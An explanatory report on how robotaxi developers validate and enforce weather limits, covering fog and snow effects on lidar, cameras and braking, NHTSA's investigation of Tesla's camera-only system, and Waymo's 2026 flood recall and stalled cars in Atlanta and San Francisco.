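Engineers who use reachability analysis drop most assumptions about how sensibly other road users will behave. For each road user, they calculate every position it could occupy at each future moment, given limits on its speed and acceleration. They accept a planned path only if the robotaxi never overlaps any of those positions at the same moment. A pedestrian who can move at 2 meters per second could be anywhere within 3 meters after 1.5 seconds, so the robotaxi must be outside that circle at that moment. After several seconds the circles cover most of the road, so engineers check only a short period ahead and require every plan to end in a safe stop.

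These calculations depend on the grip of both the robotaxi and the cars around it. To be cautious, the engineer should assume that the robotaxi is on ice and the other cars are on dry pavement, since a car that can turn and brake hard can reach more places. Under these assumptions, with the robotaxi braking at 2 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s², the following distance in the earlier example would grow to 79 meters, and other drivers would keep cutting into the gap.

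Visibility limits a car's safe speed because the engineer has to assume that something is standing just beyond the sensors' range. In fog that cuts the view to 30 meters, on a road that allows braking of 2 m/s², a car with a response time of 0.5 seconds can drive at no more than 10 meters per second, about 22 mph. It covers 5 meters before it brakes and 25 while braking. The method gives an exact answer, but only if the car correctly estimates its visibility at 30 meters and not 50.

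Adaptive stress testing searches for failures in a simulator, but it cannot prove that there are none. An algorithm chooses small disturbances at each step, such as an error in a sensor reading or a change in a pedestrian's pace, and learns which sequences lead to a crash. It looks for the most likely of these sequences by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities. Suppose a car could hit a pedestrian in two ways. In the first, the pedestrian sprints into the road, which happens in one encounter in 1,000. In the second, the pedestrian walks out normally (one in 10) and the sensors miss them for half a second (one in 20). If those two events are independent, the second crash has a probability of one in 200, so the search returns it as the more likely failure.

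The result depends entirely on the probabilities. If engineers had estimated sensor errors from dry drives, a half-second miss might look like a one in 2,000 event. The second route would then have a probability of one in 20,000, and the search would return the sprinter and overlook the failure that matters in snow. A search that includes the probability of snow will also rank every snow failure low, because snow is rare. A tester who cares about the worst case should fix the weather at heavy snow and search for the most likely failure in those conditions.

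Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also distrust simulators in general. A simulator may correctly predict the crash rate of one version of the driving software but fail for the next, because the new version might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in ways nobody has modeled.

All three methods need grip and visibility figures measured in real snow. A developer can do the calculations in Arizona, but someone has to take the measurements where it snows.

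### One system for all roads and weather

Some developers hope to build an ADS that doesn't need operating limits. They would train one system on data from every kind of road and season so that it could drive wherever a person could. This appeals on safety grounds because the car would have no sharp boundary beyond which it is helpless, so a snow flurry mid-trip would not be an emergency.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, calls its cars' cameras and artificial intelligence the "digital equivalent of eyes and a brain", according to Smart Cities Dive. In the same article, Ofir, who spoke for the self-driving software company Imagry, argued that this approach suits winter storms because Tesla's system takes cues from many kinds of nearby objects, while a car that relies on a map may get into trouble when snow changes the scene. Other experts quoted there disagreed, pointing out that Tesla's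 driver-assistance systems still need a human to watch the road.

Waslander thinks that driving in snow with cameras alone is possible, since humans manage without lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), but that it will take longer. The commercial appeal of the camera-only approach is its lower cost. In February 2025, Waslander estimated that the hardware for a Tesla cost $5,000 to $10,000, compared with $40,000 to $60,000 for the sensors, computers and installation on a Waymo.

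Tesla's driverless service has so far been much less general than the idea behind it. By summer 2026 it covered Austin, Houston, Dallas and a slice of West Miami (Scott, *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*). Tesla still opens one area at a time, and has begun where snow is rare. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar suggested that harsher winters may already have put Boston lower on its list (The Daily Upside, *Boston Wages War on Waymo*). WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis appeared in Detroit in November 2026. Detroit will be a more demanding test. NHTSA has also been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system over crashes in reduced visibility.

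Waymo also describes its software as one system for all conditions, from foggy San Francisco to snowy Denver. The two companies disagree more about which sensors a general driver needs and how much to prove before each release than about whether to build one.

General training does not remove the need for that proof. If anything, it adds to it, because a system claimed to work in all weather has to pass tests in all weather. When Tesla opened a test version of its driver-assistance software to drivers in downtown Toronto just before winter, Waslander objected that customers would have to "uncover the limits of the software on their own", as the University of Toronto Robotics Institute's *Self-driving vehicles aren't yet ready for Toronto winters* reported. That was an early version with a human at the wheel, and the objection would be far more serious for a car without a driver.

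Correcting a general system may also be difficult. Koopman notes that a school district tried to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses and failed. He speculates that the cause is "end-to-end" learning, in which the system learns to drive directly from data, with less engineering of the separate steps. Engineers may then struggle to work out which extra data would correct a fault. Even an unconfirmed explanation of this kind is a reason for concern if a developer plans to handle snow later by training on snowy data.

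### Where the worst case ends

Opponents object that "worst" has no natural end point, so a regulator who insisted on it could refuse every vehicle forever while human drivers went on crashing. After a car passed in snow, the regulator could require it to pass in an ice storm, and then in an earthquake.

This is a serious objection, and two of the works that supply the best material for the worst-case view support it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. They write that forbidding that situation "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Koopman holds that edge cases are infinite for practical purposes, because ordinary things combine in new ways. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole may be a pedestrian resting or a construction worker about to turn the sign around, and the car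 must behave differently in each case. Koopman's test is whether developers can catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, which Koopman thinks is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

The best version of this case requires validation in reasonably foreseeable conditions rather than the worst ones. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman asks of each failure whether the company could have foreseen it and whether human drivers can handle it. One Waymo car carrying a passenger could not cope with a road closure caused by a grass fire in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a police officer had to move it. Grass fires are common in California, and UL 4600 has mentioned wildfires since its first edition in 2020. By the same test, a developer in Minneapolis must deal with snow but not hurricanes.

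"Foreseeable" is still somewhat open to interpretation. New Orleans had what Waymo calls a once-in-100-year snow in the winter of 2024–25, and a developer that served only New Orleans could plausibly have ignored the possibility. But if a company operates in 30 cities, and each has a 1% chance a year of its own freak event, the company has about a 26% chance a year of facing at least one (assuming that the events are independent), which makes such events an ordinary business risk.

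With this limit, the demand is finite but still large. At 3,000 tests for each condition, as in the heavy-rain example, 20 severe but foreseeable conditions would take 60,000 tests. Most would have to be simulated, so the doubts about simulators would apply to them.

The reply also narrows the disagreement, since both sides would require the Minneapolis developer to deal with snow. A weather limit only requires the car to recognize snow and stop safely, but Koopman's comparison with human drivers may require more, since most Minneapolis drivers caught in ordinary snow slow down and keep driving.

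## What snow, fog and rain do to sensing and braking

Drivers slow down in snow because they cannot see as far or stop as quickly. Robotaxis have the same limits, and engineers can estimate how severe they are.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

Fog droplets scatter some of the light traveling from the scene to a camera and scatter stray daylight into the lens, so distant objects fade to gray. Falling snow adds bright streaks and hides parts of objects. Spray from a truck acts like a moving patch of fog and also wets the lens. Moisture on a lens blurs the image and makes bright lights look larger, and ice can block the view completely, according to Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023). Aurora's trucks have nozzles that clean each lens in milliseconds with air and washer fluid, but they can't remove the fog, snow or spray between the lens and the scene.

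Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but rain and snow scatter and weaken its pulses (*Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Some of the light bounces off flakes or drops and returns early, so the sensor reports points where there is nothing solid. Aurora describes the result as a cloud that seems to hover around the truck. Spray can be even more confusing, because its false points cluster behind a moving vehicle, where a real object might be.

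Automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 millimeters long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unaffected. *FogDrive* (2026), which describes a simulated driving dataset, ranks cameras as the sensors that fog degrades most, followed by lidar. But *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that radar provides only coarse shapes. The test car in *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a radar that can separate objects 1.25 degrees apart and a lidar that can separate those 0.2 degrees apart. At 50 meters, those angles span about 1.1 meters and 17 centimeters, so the radar could merge a pedestrian with a parked car beside them.

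Snow on the road hides lane markings from cameras, which detect the paint by its color, and from lidar, which detects it by how strongly it reflects. Radar detects paint poorly in any weather. A car that relies on its map instead may be surrounded by drivers following ruts that don't match the mapped lanes.

### How much light gets through fog

The extinction coefficient α measures how quickly fog weakens light. It is about 3.9 divided by the visibility, which is the distance at which a dark object keeps only 2% of its contrast against the sky. Light that travels a distance R through fog keeps a fraction e^(−αR) of its strength. A lidar pulse travels to a target at distance R and back, so it keeps e^(−2αR).

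Suppose a stalled car is 50 meters ahead and the visibility is 200 meters. The extinction coefficient is 3.9/200, or 0.0195 per meter, and about 14% of the lidar signal survives the 100-meter round trip. If the visibility falls by three quarters, to 50 meters, the coefficient rises to 0.078 and only about 0.04% survives, so the signal is about 350 times weaker.

The lidar's range shrinks much less than that, because the signal also weakens with distance in clear air. *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates a lidar's range in rain from its range in normal conditions, and the same approach works for fog. A lidar that can just detect the stalled car at 200 meters in clear air can detect it at about 61 meters in fog with 200 meters of visibility, and at about 26 meters in fog with 50 meters of visibility.

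These ranges are optimistic because the calculation ignores light reflected by the fog, which can hide a weak echo from a car. Some newer lidars record the whole returning signal, so software may be able to find the weak echo behind the fog's stronger one. *Fog-FWL* (2026) presents a dataset for this purpose, but its real recordings so far cover only artificial fog and nearby vehicles.

### Perception in real bad weather

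Software can detect a car from a weak signal and miss one that returns a strong signal, so researchers have to test detection on recordings from real weather. One recent result is the opposite of what most people would expect.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five programs that detect cars in lidar data on two datasets. The first contains 4,100 labeled frames, with 30,104 cars, from Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Snowflakes made up as much as 28% of the points in a frame. For this test, the detectors had been trained only on clear-weather data. The second contains 7,000 frames from the Canadian winter drives that Waslander and colleagues released. Because its lidar was of a different type, Yang and Bos retrained the detectors on half of the data with the snowflakes filtered out, then tested them on the other half with the snowflakes left in.

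In both datasets, the detectors became more accurate as the snowfall got heavier. The falling snow itself did some harm. When Yang and Bos filtered out the flakes, average precision (a standard measure of detection accuracy) rose by an average of 6.72% on the Michigan data, though it hardly changed on the Canadian data. But accuracy still rose with snowfall after the filtering, so something other than the flakes must explain the trend.

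In the Michigan data, cars returned more laser points when snowfall was heavier (a correlation of 0.82), though they were not significantly closer to the sensor. The snow on the cars seems to be the reason. A layer of snow makes a car slightly larger and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas shiny paint can reflect a pulse away from the sensor. Yang and Bos found both effects in a separate controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles.

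Lidar may still be unreliable in a snowstorm. The Michigan data contained too few pedestrians and other objects to evaluate, and a person who has just stepped out of a building isn't covered in a thick layer of snow. In *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, Hughes (2026) reported that snow-covered objects can become hard to detect, though experts thought Waymo could overcome the problem with more time and training data. An earlier study cited by Yang and Bos found that vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow, but it combined recordings from several kinds of lidar, so differences between the sensors may explain part of the fall.

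The Michigan result is a concern for anyone who reads a safety case, because a developer could truthfully report that its car detects vehicles better in heavy snow than in light snow, and that average would not show how well the car detects pedestrians. Yang and Bos warn against judging detectors by weather severity alone. A developer would also need to break down the results by object type and by how many laser points each object returns.

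Datasets can also lack categories for combined conditions. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a small dataset from a car with five cameras, which researchers drove on campus, highway, residential and rural routes. They recorded each route in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light, and added a campus drive in good light, for a total of 25 scenarios. The dataset treats weather and light as separate categories, so it has no category for fog at night.

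Earlier datasets also had gaps. *FogDrive* lists Seeing Through Fog, which covered about 10,000 kilometers with several kinds of sensor, and ACDC, which had only about 1,000 fog images, all from cameras.

### Whether simulated weather predicts the real thing

Real storms are rare and hard to schedule, so developers want to add simulated fog and snow to clear-weather recordings. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works. They drove about 700 kilometers in and around Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024, and recorded 2,206 frames in light snow, 1,198 in moderate snow and 1,604 in fog. They trained detectors on clear-weather data, then tested them on the real bad-weather frames and on several simulated versions. The scores below are for detecting cars, and higher is better.

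| Sensor and weather | Real weather | Simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, light snow | 54 | 15–33 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58 | 19–33 |
| Camera, light snow | 25 | 22–39 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9 | 15–39 |
| Camera, fog | 8 | 23–39 |

The simulations underestimated lidar performance in snow and greatly overestimated camera performance in fog and moderate snow. In fog, even the closest simulation gave the camera a score almost three times the real one. A developer can't correct for this with a single safety margin, because the errors run in opposite directions.

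Snow on the cars may explain part of the lidar result. Yang and Bos point out that simulations usually add flakes to the air but not snow to the vehicles. However, Wang and colleagues made their simulated weather from separate clear-weather drives, so some of the gap between the two sets of scores could come from differences in streets and traffic rather than weather.

The radar scores have the same problem. In real fog, the detector scored 9 with one radar and 3 with the other, compared with 33 and 25 in light snow. The fog recordings may have contained harder scenes, so these scores do not necessarily contradict the claim that fog barely affects radar. The paper also gives two different detectors the same real-fog lidar score, which looks like a copying error, so that score is best ignored.

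Training on simulated weather did not help either. A lidar detector trained this way scored 37 in real light snow and 40 in real moderate snow, while the same type of detector trained on clear weather scored 54 and 58.

Fog is particularly difficult to simulate for lidar. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that there is no established standard and that one simple model was designed to reproduce measurements from a 30-meter fog chamber. A developer who used that model to test detection at 50 meters would be extrapolating. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* tries to make simulated lidar data more realistic by combining physical formulas with a program that learns from real Canadian snow data.

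All these studies weaken the idea that a developer can validate its car for winter mainly by computer, but they measure only detection. *ObsDriveBench* notes that researchers have largely neglected how a car then makes decisions when its sensors disagree.

### Slowing down

A car that detects an obstacle still needs room to stop. The braking distance is v²/2μg, where v is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tires and road, and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². The table uses typical friction values for dry road, packed snow and ice. For deep water, it uses the value toward which friction falls in the formula that Yu and colleagues use for wet roads.

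| Road surface | Friction | Braking distance from 40 mph | Highest speed that allows a stop within 50 m | The same, with a 0.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 23 m | 59 mph | 51 mph |
| Deep water | 0.4 | 41 m | 44 mph | 40 mph |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 65 m | 35 mph | 32 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 163 m | 22 mph | 21 mph |

Suppose falling snow limits the robotaxi's view to 50 meters on a 40 mph road. At 40 mph on packed snow, it would need 65 meters to brake, so it could not stop for a stalled car that appeared at the edge of its view. At 32 mph it could stop in time, even after a half-second reaction. To do the same on ice, it would have to slow to about 21 mph.

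The robotaxi can therefore slow down instead of stopping altogether. In ordinary snow it has to slow only modestly, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Aurora said in 2023 that its trucks would slow down when rain, snow or fog affected visibility, and would pull over only if conditions became too bad even for reduced speed. It also said that it scheduled its hauls for clear conditions, so slowing down was mainly a response to unexpected storms.

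Yu and colleagues propose a speed limit that changes with the rain. It is the lowest of three speeds: the highest speed at which the car could stop within its lidar's current range, the speed at which its tires would start to ride up on the water (hydroplaning), and the legal limit. By the rough formula they cite, a tire inflated to 220 kilopascals would hydroplane at about 59 mph. The hydroplaning limit would rarely matter to a robotaxi on city streets, but it could on a freeway.

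A developer could write the same idea into its ODD by allowing snow but tying the maximum speed to visibility and grip. This would move the developer some way toward the worst-case position, because it would have to validate its car in snow. Validating the car at those reduced speeds would be easier than proving it safe at 40 mph in the same conditions, and the car would reach the edge of its ODD less often than if snow were excluded.

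Slowing down doesn't solve everything, though. The table is based on a clear view of 50 meters, but a child who runs out between parked cars may be only 15 meters away. To stop in that distance after a half-second reaction, the robotaxi could drive no faster than about 25 mph on a dry road, 17 mph on packed snow and 11 mph on ice. People might accept 17 mph on a residential street, but a truck going that slowly on a freeway would be a hazard to the drivers behind it.

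Cars take longer to stop on ice when going downhill. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car going down a 6% slope has about 40% of the net braking force it would have on flat ground, so it needs about 125 meters to stop from 22 mph instead of 50. On a 10% slope it cannot stop, so the only safe choice is to keep the car off that street.

The car also has to estimate the friction, preferably before it needs to brake. If it mistakes ice for packed snow and drives at 32 mph when it can see only 50 meters ahead, it will hit a stalled car at about 25 mph even if it brakes as hard as it can. If the developer cannot show that the car estimates friction reliably, the safe assumption is ice, and most of the advantage of slowing down disappears.

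### Tesla's cameras in reduced visibility

A vehicle that doesn't detect reduced visibility will not slow down for it. A US investigation of Tesla concerns this kind of failure in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the company's driver-assistance system. The investigation does not cover Tesla's driverless service.

A Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian on November 28, 2023. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls this the most serious of the crashes that led to the investigation. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, after four reported crashes. The evaluation eventually covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

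In mid-2021, Tesla started replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, a choice that is hard to reverse once millions of cars are on the road. It also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and warn the driver. On June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, Tesla began developing an update to that software.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This is the last investigative step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). By then NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, including the fatal one and one that caused an injury, and was examining six more incidents.

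NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In other crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

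The nine crashes happened in glare, fog and airborne dust, not snow, and they don't give a crash rate without the number of miles the cars drove in poor visibility. The case also doesn't settle whether cameras alone are enough. The alleged defect is that the system failed to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver in time, whereas a driverless car would have nobody to warn.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked for the maximum distance at which the system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA could use those distances to do the stopping calculation for Tesla's cars.

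The letter also asks Tesla whether some public statements are accurate, including its claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's claim that it can operate in all conditions. It asks why a 2024 update changed the degraded-vision alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but on August 6 NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

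## Whether a weather limit can be enforced

A robotaxi's software can check a whole route against a geofence before the trip starts, but it cannot check a weather limit this way. Storms move, and the car has to infer where a storm's edge is from forecasts or from sensors that the storm may already be degrading. A front advancing at 30 mph, faster than a car travels in city traffic, crosses a ten-mile-wide service area in 20 minutes, roughly the length of one trip.

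A weather limit also has no clear boundary. A puddle becomes a flood gradually, and one street can flood while the next drains normally.

### From the forecast to a safe stop

To enforce the limit, a developer follows forecasts and official alerts and keeps its cars off the road when bad weather looks likely. If the weather arrives anyway, the car has to detect it. The software must determine that the car has left its ODD and bring it to a minimal risk condition. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

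Forecasts are the easiest protection, since one decision can take a whole fleet out of danger. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) reported that Waymo paused service in the city because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service and had resumed by the next day. But an alert covers a whole area, and a flood may fill only a single underpass. According to Waymo (2022), weather stations typically stand at airports, and conditions can differ even between San Francisco International Airport and the city's Sunset district. One station, on top of Mount Umunhum, is 3,553 feet above sea level. Most Bay Area clouds lie between 1,500 and 2,500 feet, so it cannot observe the weather below them. Waymo therefore made its own weather map. Even a perfect rainfall map would not show which streets are flooded, because the depth of water on a street also depends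 on drains, slopes and tides.

The developer must also decide how likely a flood has to be before it pauses service. Suppose letting the fleet run into a flood would cost 50 times as much as a day without service. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 2%. When the chance is 2%, 49 of every 50 pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, and a company that earns nothing during a pause will be tempted to wait for a more certain forecast.

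The car's sensors have to detect any conditions the forecast missed. Flat water can reflect a laser pulse away from the car, and muddy water hides the road from cameras, so the car may detect water but be unable to measure its depth. A detailed map can help it estimate the depth. If the road falls at 3% and the water begins 20 meters before the lowest point, the water at that point should be about 60 centimeters deep, provided the road underneath has not washed away.

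A more sensitive detector also produces more false alarms. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stretches of standing water on a rainy day, and 10 of them are too deep to cross. A detector that catches 95% of the deep ones and wrongly flags 2% of the shallow ones would stop the cars about 110 times, about 100 of them needlessly. The developer could cut the needless stops to 10 by making the detector less sensitive. But if the detector then caught only 70% of the deep stretches, about three cars would drive into water too deep to cross.

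Once the car has detected the water, the software needs a different rule from those written for snow or fog. Slowing down helps in those conditions because it gives the car room to stop for an obstacle, but 60 centimeters of water is too deep to drive through, even slowly. The car has to stop before the water, turn around or take another lane.

Trying to reach a safe stop can put a car in danger. Most streets slope from the middle toward the gutters, so a car that pulls over to the curb in a flood may drive into the deepest water on the street.

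The failures at each step add up. Suppose that 1,000 trips a year would meet a flood if nobody intervened, and that forecasts keep 90% of them off the road. The cars detect the water on 98% of the remaining trips, the software then makes the right decision 99% of the time, and the cars find a safe place to stop 95% of the time. About eight trips still end badly. The car misses the water in two, detects it but drives on in one, and stops somewhere dangerous in five. If forecasts keep only half of the trips off the road because the storms are sudden, the total rises to about 39. These figures are optimistic because the failures are not independent. The rain that causes the flood also weakens the sensors and fills the places where a car might stop.

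### The floods of 2026

The incident that led to the recall happened on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and proceeded at reduced speed. The Next Web reported that the flood swept the car into a creek, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that nobody was hurt.

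So the car's sensors worked, but its decision was wrong. The Next Web attributed this to the lack of any hard-stop condition for water in the car's path. Waymo left the cause blank in its filing but described the defect similarly, saying that on higher-speed roads its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a lane that may be impassable. At 40 mph, on a road wet enough to cut friction to 0.4, a car needs about 50 meters to react and stop. The San Antonio car detected the water early enough to slow down, so it may well have had room to stop.

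On April 24, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected for vehicles that share the same automated driver. It had already applied an interim remedy to all of them on the day of the flood. The remedy used weather controls and map changes to narrow the approved scope of operation, excluding more of the times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads.

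This remedy was quick and sensible, but it did not address the step that had failed. It made a car less likely to encounter a flood but, as far as the filing shows, did not change how the car would respond to one. The map changes also turned part of the weather limit into a geofence, which is much easier to enforce. A geofence works much better for roads known to flood than for streets that flood unexpectedly.

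When NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11, it noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that a permanent remedy was still under development, and it required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have made a final remedy public by early December 2026.

On May 20, a storm in Atlanta tested the interim remedy. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the storm came so fast that streets flooded before any flash flood advisory went out. It added that official alerts were "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring, but the other inputs did not keep the cars off the road either. Waymo said that "a handful" of cars were delayed, and another needed recovery. Reports differ on whether that car had stopped at the water or driven into it.

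Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in another of Waymo's cars, which got stuck three times. It first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church parking lot, where a customer service agent had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes, and got out by itself. It got stuck the third time under a bridge, where it took the right lane, which held more water, while other cars moved more easily through the left one. An agent had to reverse it again. The 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

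This is one passenger's account, and Knudsen could not know what the sensors had detected. On the flooded road, the car may have missed the water or misjudged its depth. In the parking lot, though, the fallback maneuver itself took the car into the flood.

The newspaper also asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood with some other cause, such as a burst water main, and got no answer. No forecast or weather restriction would help in that case, so the response would depend entirely on the car.

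Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and paused it in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms (Quartz, 2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* also lists Austin and reports that Waymo was still working on software for flooded roads.

The cities waited very different lengths of time. Waymo had resumed service in Dallas by August 4 and in Houston by August 20, when it opened each to all riders. In May, Electrek (2026) expected San Antonio's service to resume within the week, but CultureMap San Antonio later reported that customers there had waited about five months after the flood. The April floodwater must have drained long before then, so Waymo was presumably waiting for something other than better weather, such as confidence in its precautions.

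### Stalled cars in San Francisco

On the morning of November 18, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reported that Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping service entirely. Waymo announced the pause in its app shortly after 11 a.m.

By then some cars were already having problems. At about 10:20, water spouting from manhole covers had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only lanes drivers could still use. Several others apparently stalled on the same street. At around the same time, Edward Frazer, a passenger elsewhere in the city, posted that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that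 he could no longer reach support.

The San Antonio car kept driving when it should have stopped, while the Oak Street car stopped where stopping made things worse. A developer that makes its cars more cautious about water should expect some failures like the one on Oak Street, though Waymo has not said whether it changed its cars' responses between April and November. Frazer's ride resembles the sensitive detector in the puddle example. Each of the ten stops may have been reasonable alone, but together they left a passenger stranded in a flooding city.

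Some human drivers did not cope either. Firefighters rescued two people from their cars in floodwater at about 10:35 that morning, according to Barmann. A comparison of the robotaxis with human drivers should count those two as well as the drivers who got through.

Waymo acted earlier before the next storm, announcing on Sunday, November 22, that it would pause service across the Bay Area from 4 a.m. the next day. It cited severe storm forecasts, "historic King Tides" (the highest tides of the year) and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel. Barmann reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) that the pause was indefinite, and it is unclear when service resumed.

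The storm of November 23 was the kind that is easy to forecast. Astronomers can calculate tides years in advance, and forecasters can often track a large Pacific storm for days. The Atlanta flood came without such warning. Pausing service can therefore enforce a weather limit against large, slow storms, but it does little about a cloudburst over one neighborhood. A pause also leaves would-be passengers without rides, and some will drive themselves instead.

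### When a stopped car is in danger

Even before the floods, Waymo's cars had caused problems by standing still, although developers usually treat stopping as the safe default. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, some cars pulled over and others stopped where they were, according to Fortune (2025), and some blocked intersections. Waymo blamed the gridlock primarily on the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). That may be right, but a car stopped at a dark intersection still takes up a lane that other drivers need.

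Rising water is worse, because it endangers the people inside the stopped car. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. If it weighs 2,200 kilograms and covers about 9 square meters, that happens when the water is about 25 centimeters above its underside. With 15 centimeters of ground clearance, it floats in about 40 centimeters of water if none leaks in. The tires lose grip before that, because the water carries more of the car's weight as it rises. On November 18, the water in part of San Francisco's Mission District reportedly reached about three feet, or 90 centimeters.

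Knudsen's app first estimated that roadside help would arrive in 54 minutes. Water rising 8 millimeters a minute would float a parked car in 50 minutes. A car that stops on dry pavement at the bottom of a dip can therefore meet the definition of a minimal risk condition when it stops, yet be afloat before help arrives.

If the developer's map includes the height of the road, the software can reduce this danger by preferring places to stop that are above the surrounding streets, and by rejecting underpasses and low parking lots during heavy rain. It can also plan to move the car again if the water rises, but then it has to keep working in the conditions the car was supposed to retreat from.

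Remote staff are a weak substitute. An agent got Knudsen's car out of the water twice, which shows that remote help can work when few cars need it. In San Francisco, Frazer guessed that too many passengers were calling at once. Nobody outside Waymo can confirm that, but when a storm strands many cars at once, calls will queue in the same way.

### Arguing that an exit will be safe

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* asks developers to support claims about ODD exits, and trying to support them would have exposed the problem in San Antonio. The car detected the water but did not start a maneuver to stop, so the claim that detection triggers the maneuver was false for floods on faster roads. Testing only the detector would have missed this failure.

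The Oak Street case is harder to cover with this kind of argument. The car apparently detected the water and stopped. The usual definition of a minimal risk condition includes a stop in the lane of travel, so a developer who counted how often exits ended in that condition could have counted this one as a success too. The safety case needs a further claim about where the car stops, for instance that it is clear of rising water and leaves a passable lane open. The evidence would have to come from flooded streets or simulations of them.

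Engineers have also proposed ways for a car to recognize the edge of its ODD while driving. Yu and colleagues proposed a speed limit based on rain, which suits a car in a downpour. On Oak Street, however, the water was coming up through manholes, so the rain falling on the car was the wrong thing to measure.

Another approach is to monitor the car's performance instead of the weather. The car stops if its sensors' range shrinks or its wheels slip, so the developer does not have to list every kind of bad weather. This would catch many conditions that nobody thought of, provided that the car detects its own decline. But in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the driver-assistance system detected the loss of visibility too late or not at all. The approach also fails for some floods. If a water main bursts on a clear day, every sensor works perfectly and the tires grip well until the car is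 in the water, so the developer still needs a detector made for water.

Suppose that a fleet has 3,000 cars and that each leaves its ODD unexpectedly five times a year, for 15,000 exits in total. If the developer will accept one bad exit a year, it has to show that at most one exit in 15,000 goes wrong. At 95% confidence, this exit argument would need about 45,000 tests without a failure, 15 times as many as the heavy-rain target of one failure in 1,000.

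Pausing service reduces the number of tests needed. If pauses ahead of forecast storms prevented 90% of the exits, 1,500 would remain and about 4,500 tests would be enough. In a city with few storms, the reduced testing is probably worth the lost service. But the remaining exits would come from storms that forecasters missed, such as the one in Atlanta, and the developer would have to draw its tests from those. A set of tests based on all storms would include too many slow, well-forecast ones and make the fleet look safer than it is.

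### How far the proof has to reach

Some people conclude from cases like these that even validation for deployment conditions must include proof of what happens outside the ODD. They would let a developer exclude floods, but only if it showed that its cars detect them and respond safely. Koopman and Fratrik's stricter version of the method comes close to this position.

Good forecasting would make the proof unnecessary only if it could keep a car out of every flood, and forecasts are not reliable on the scale of a single street. In Atlanta, the flood came before the advisory, a month after Waymo had added weather restrictions to its whole fleet.

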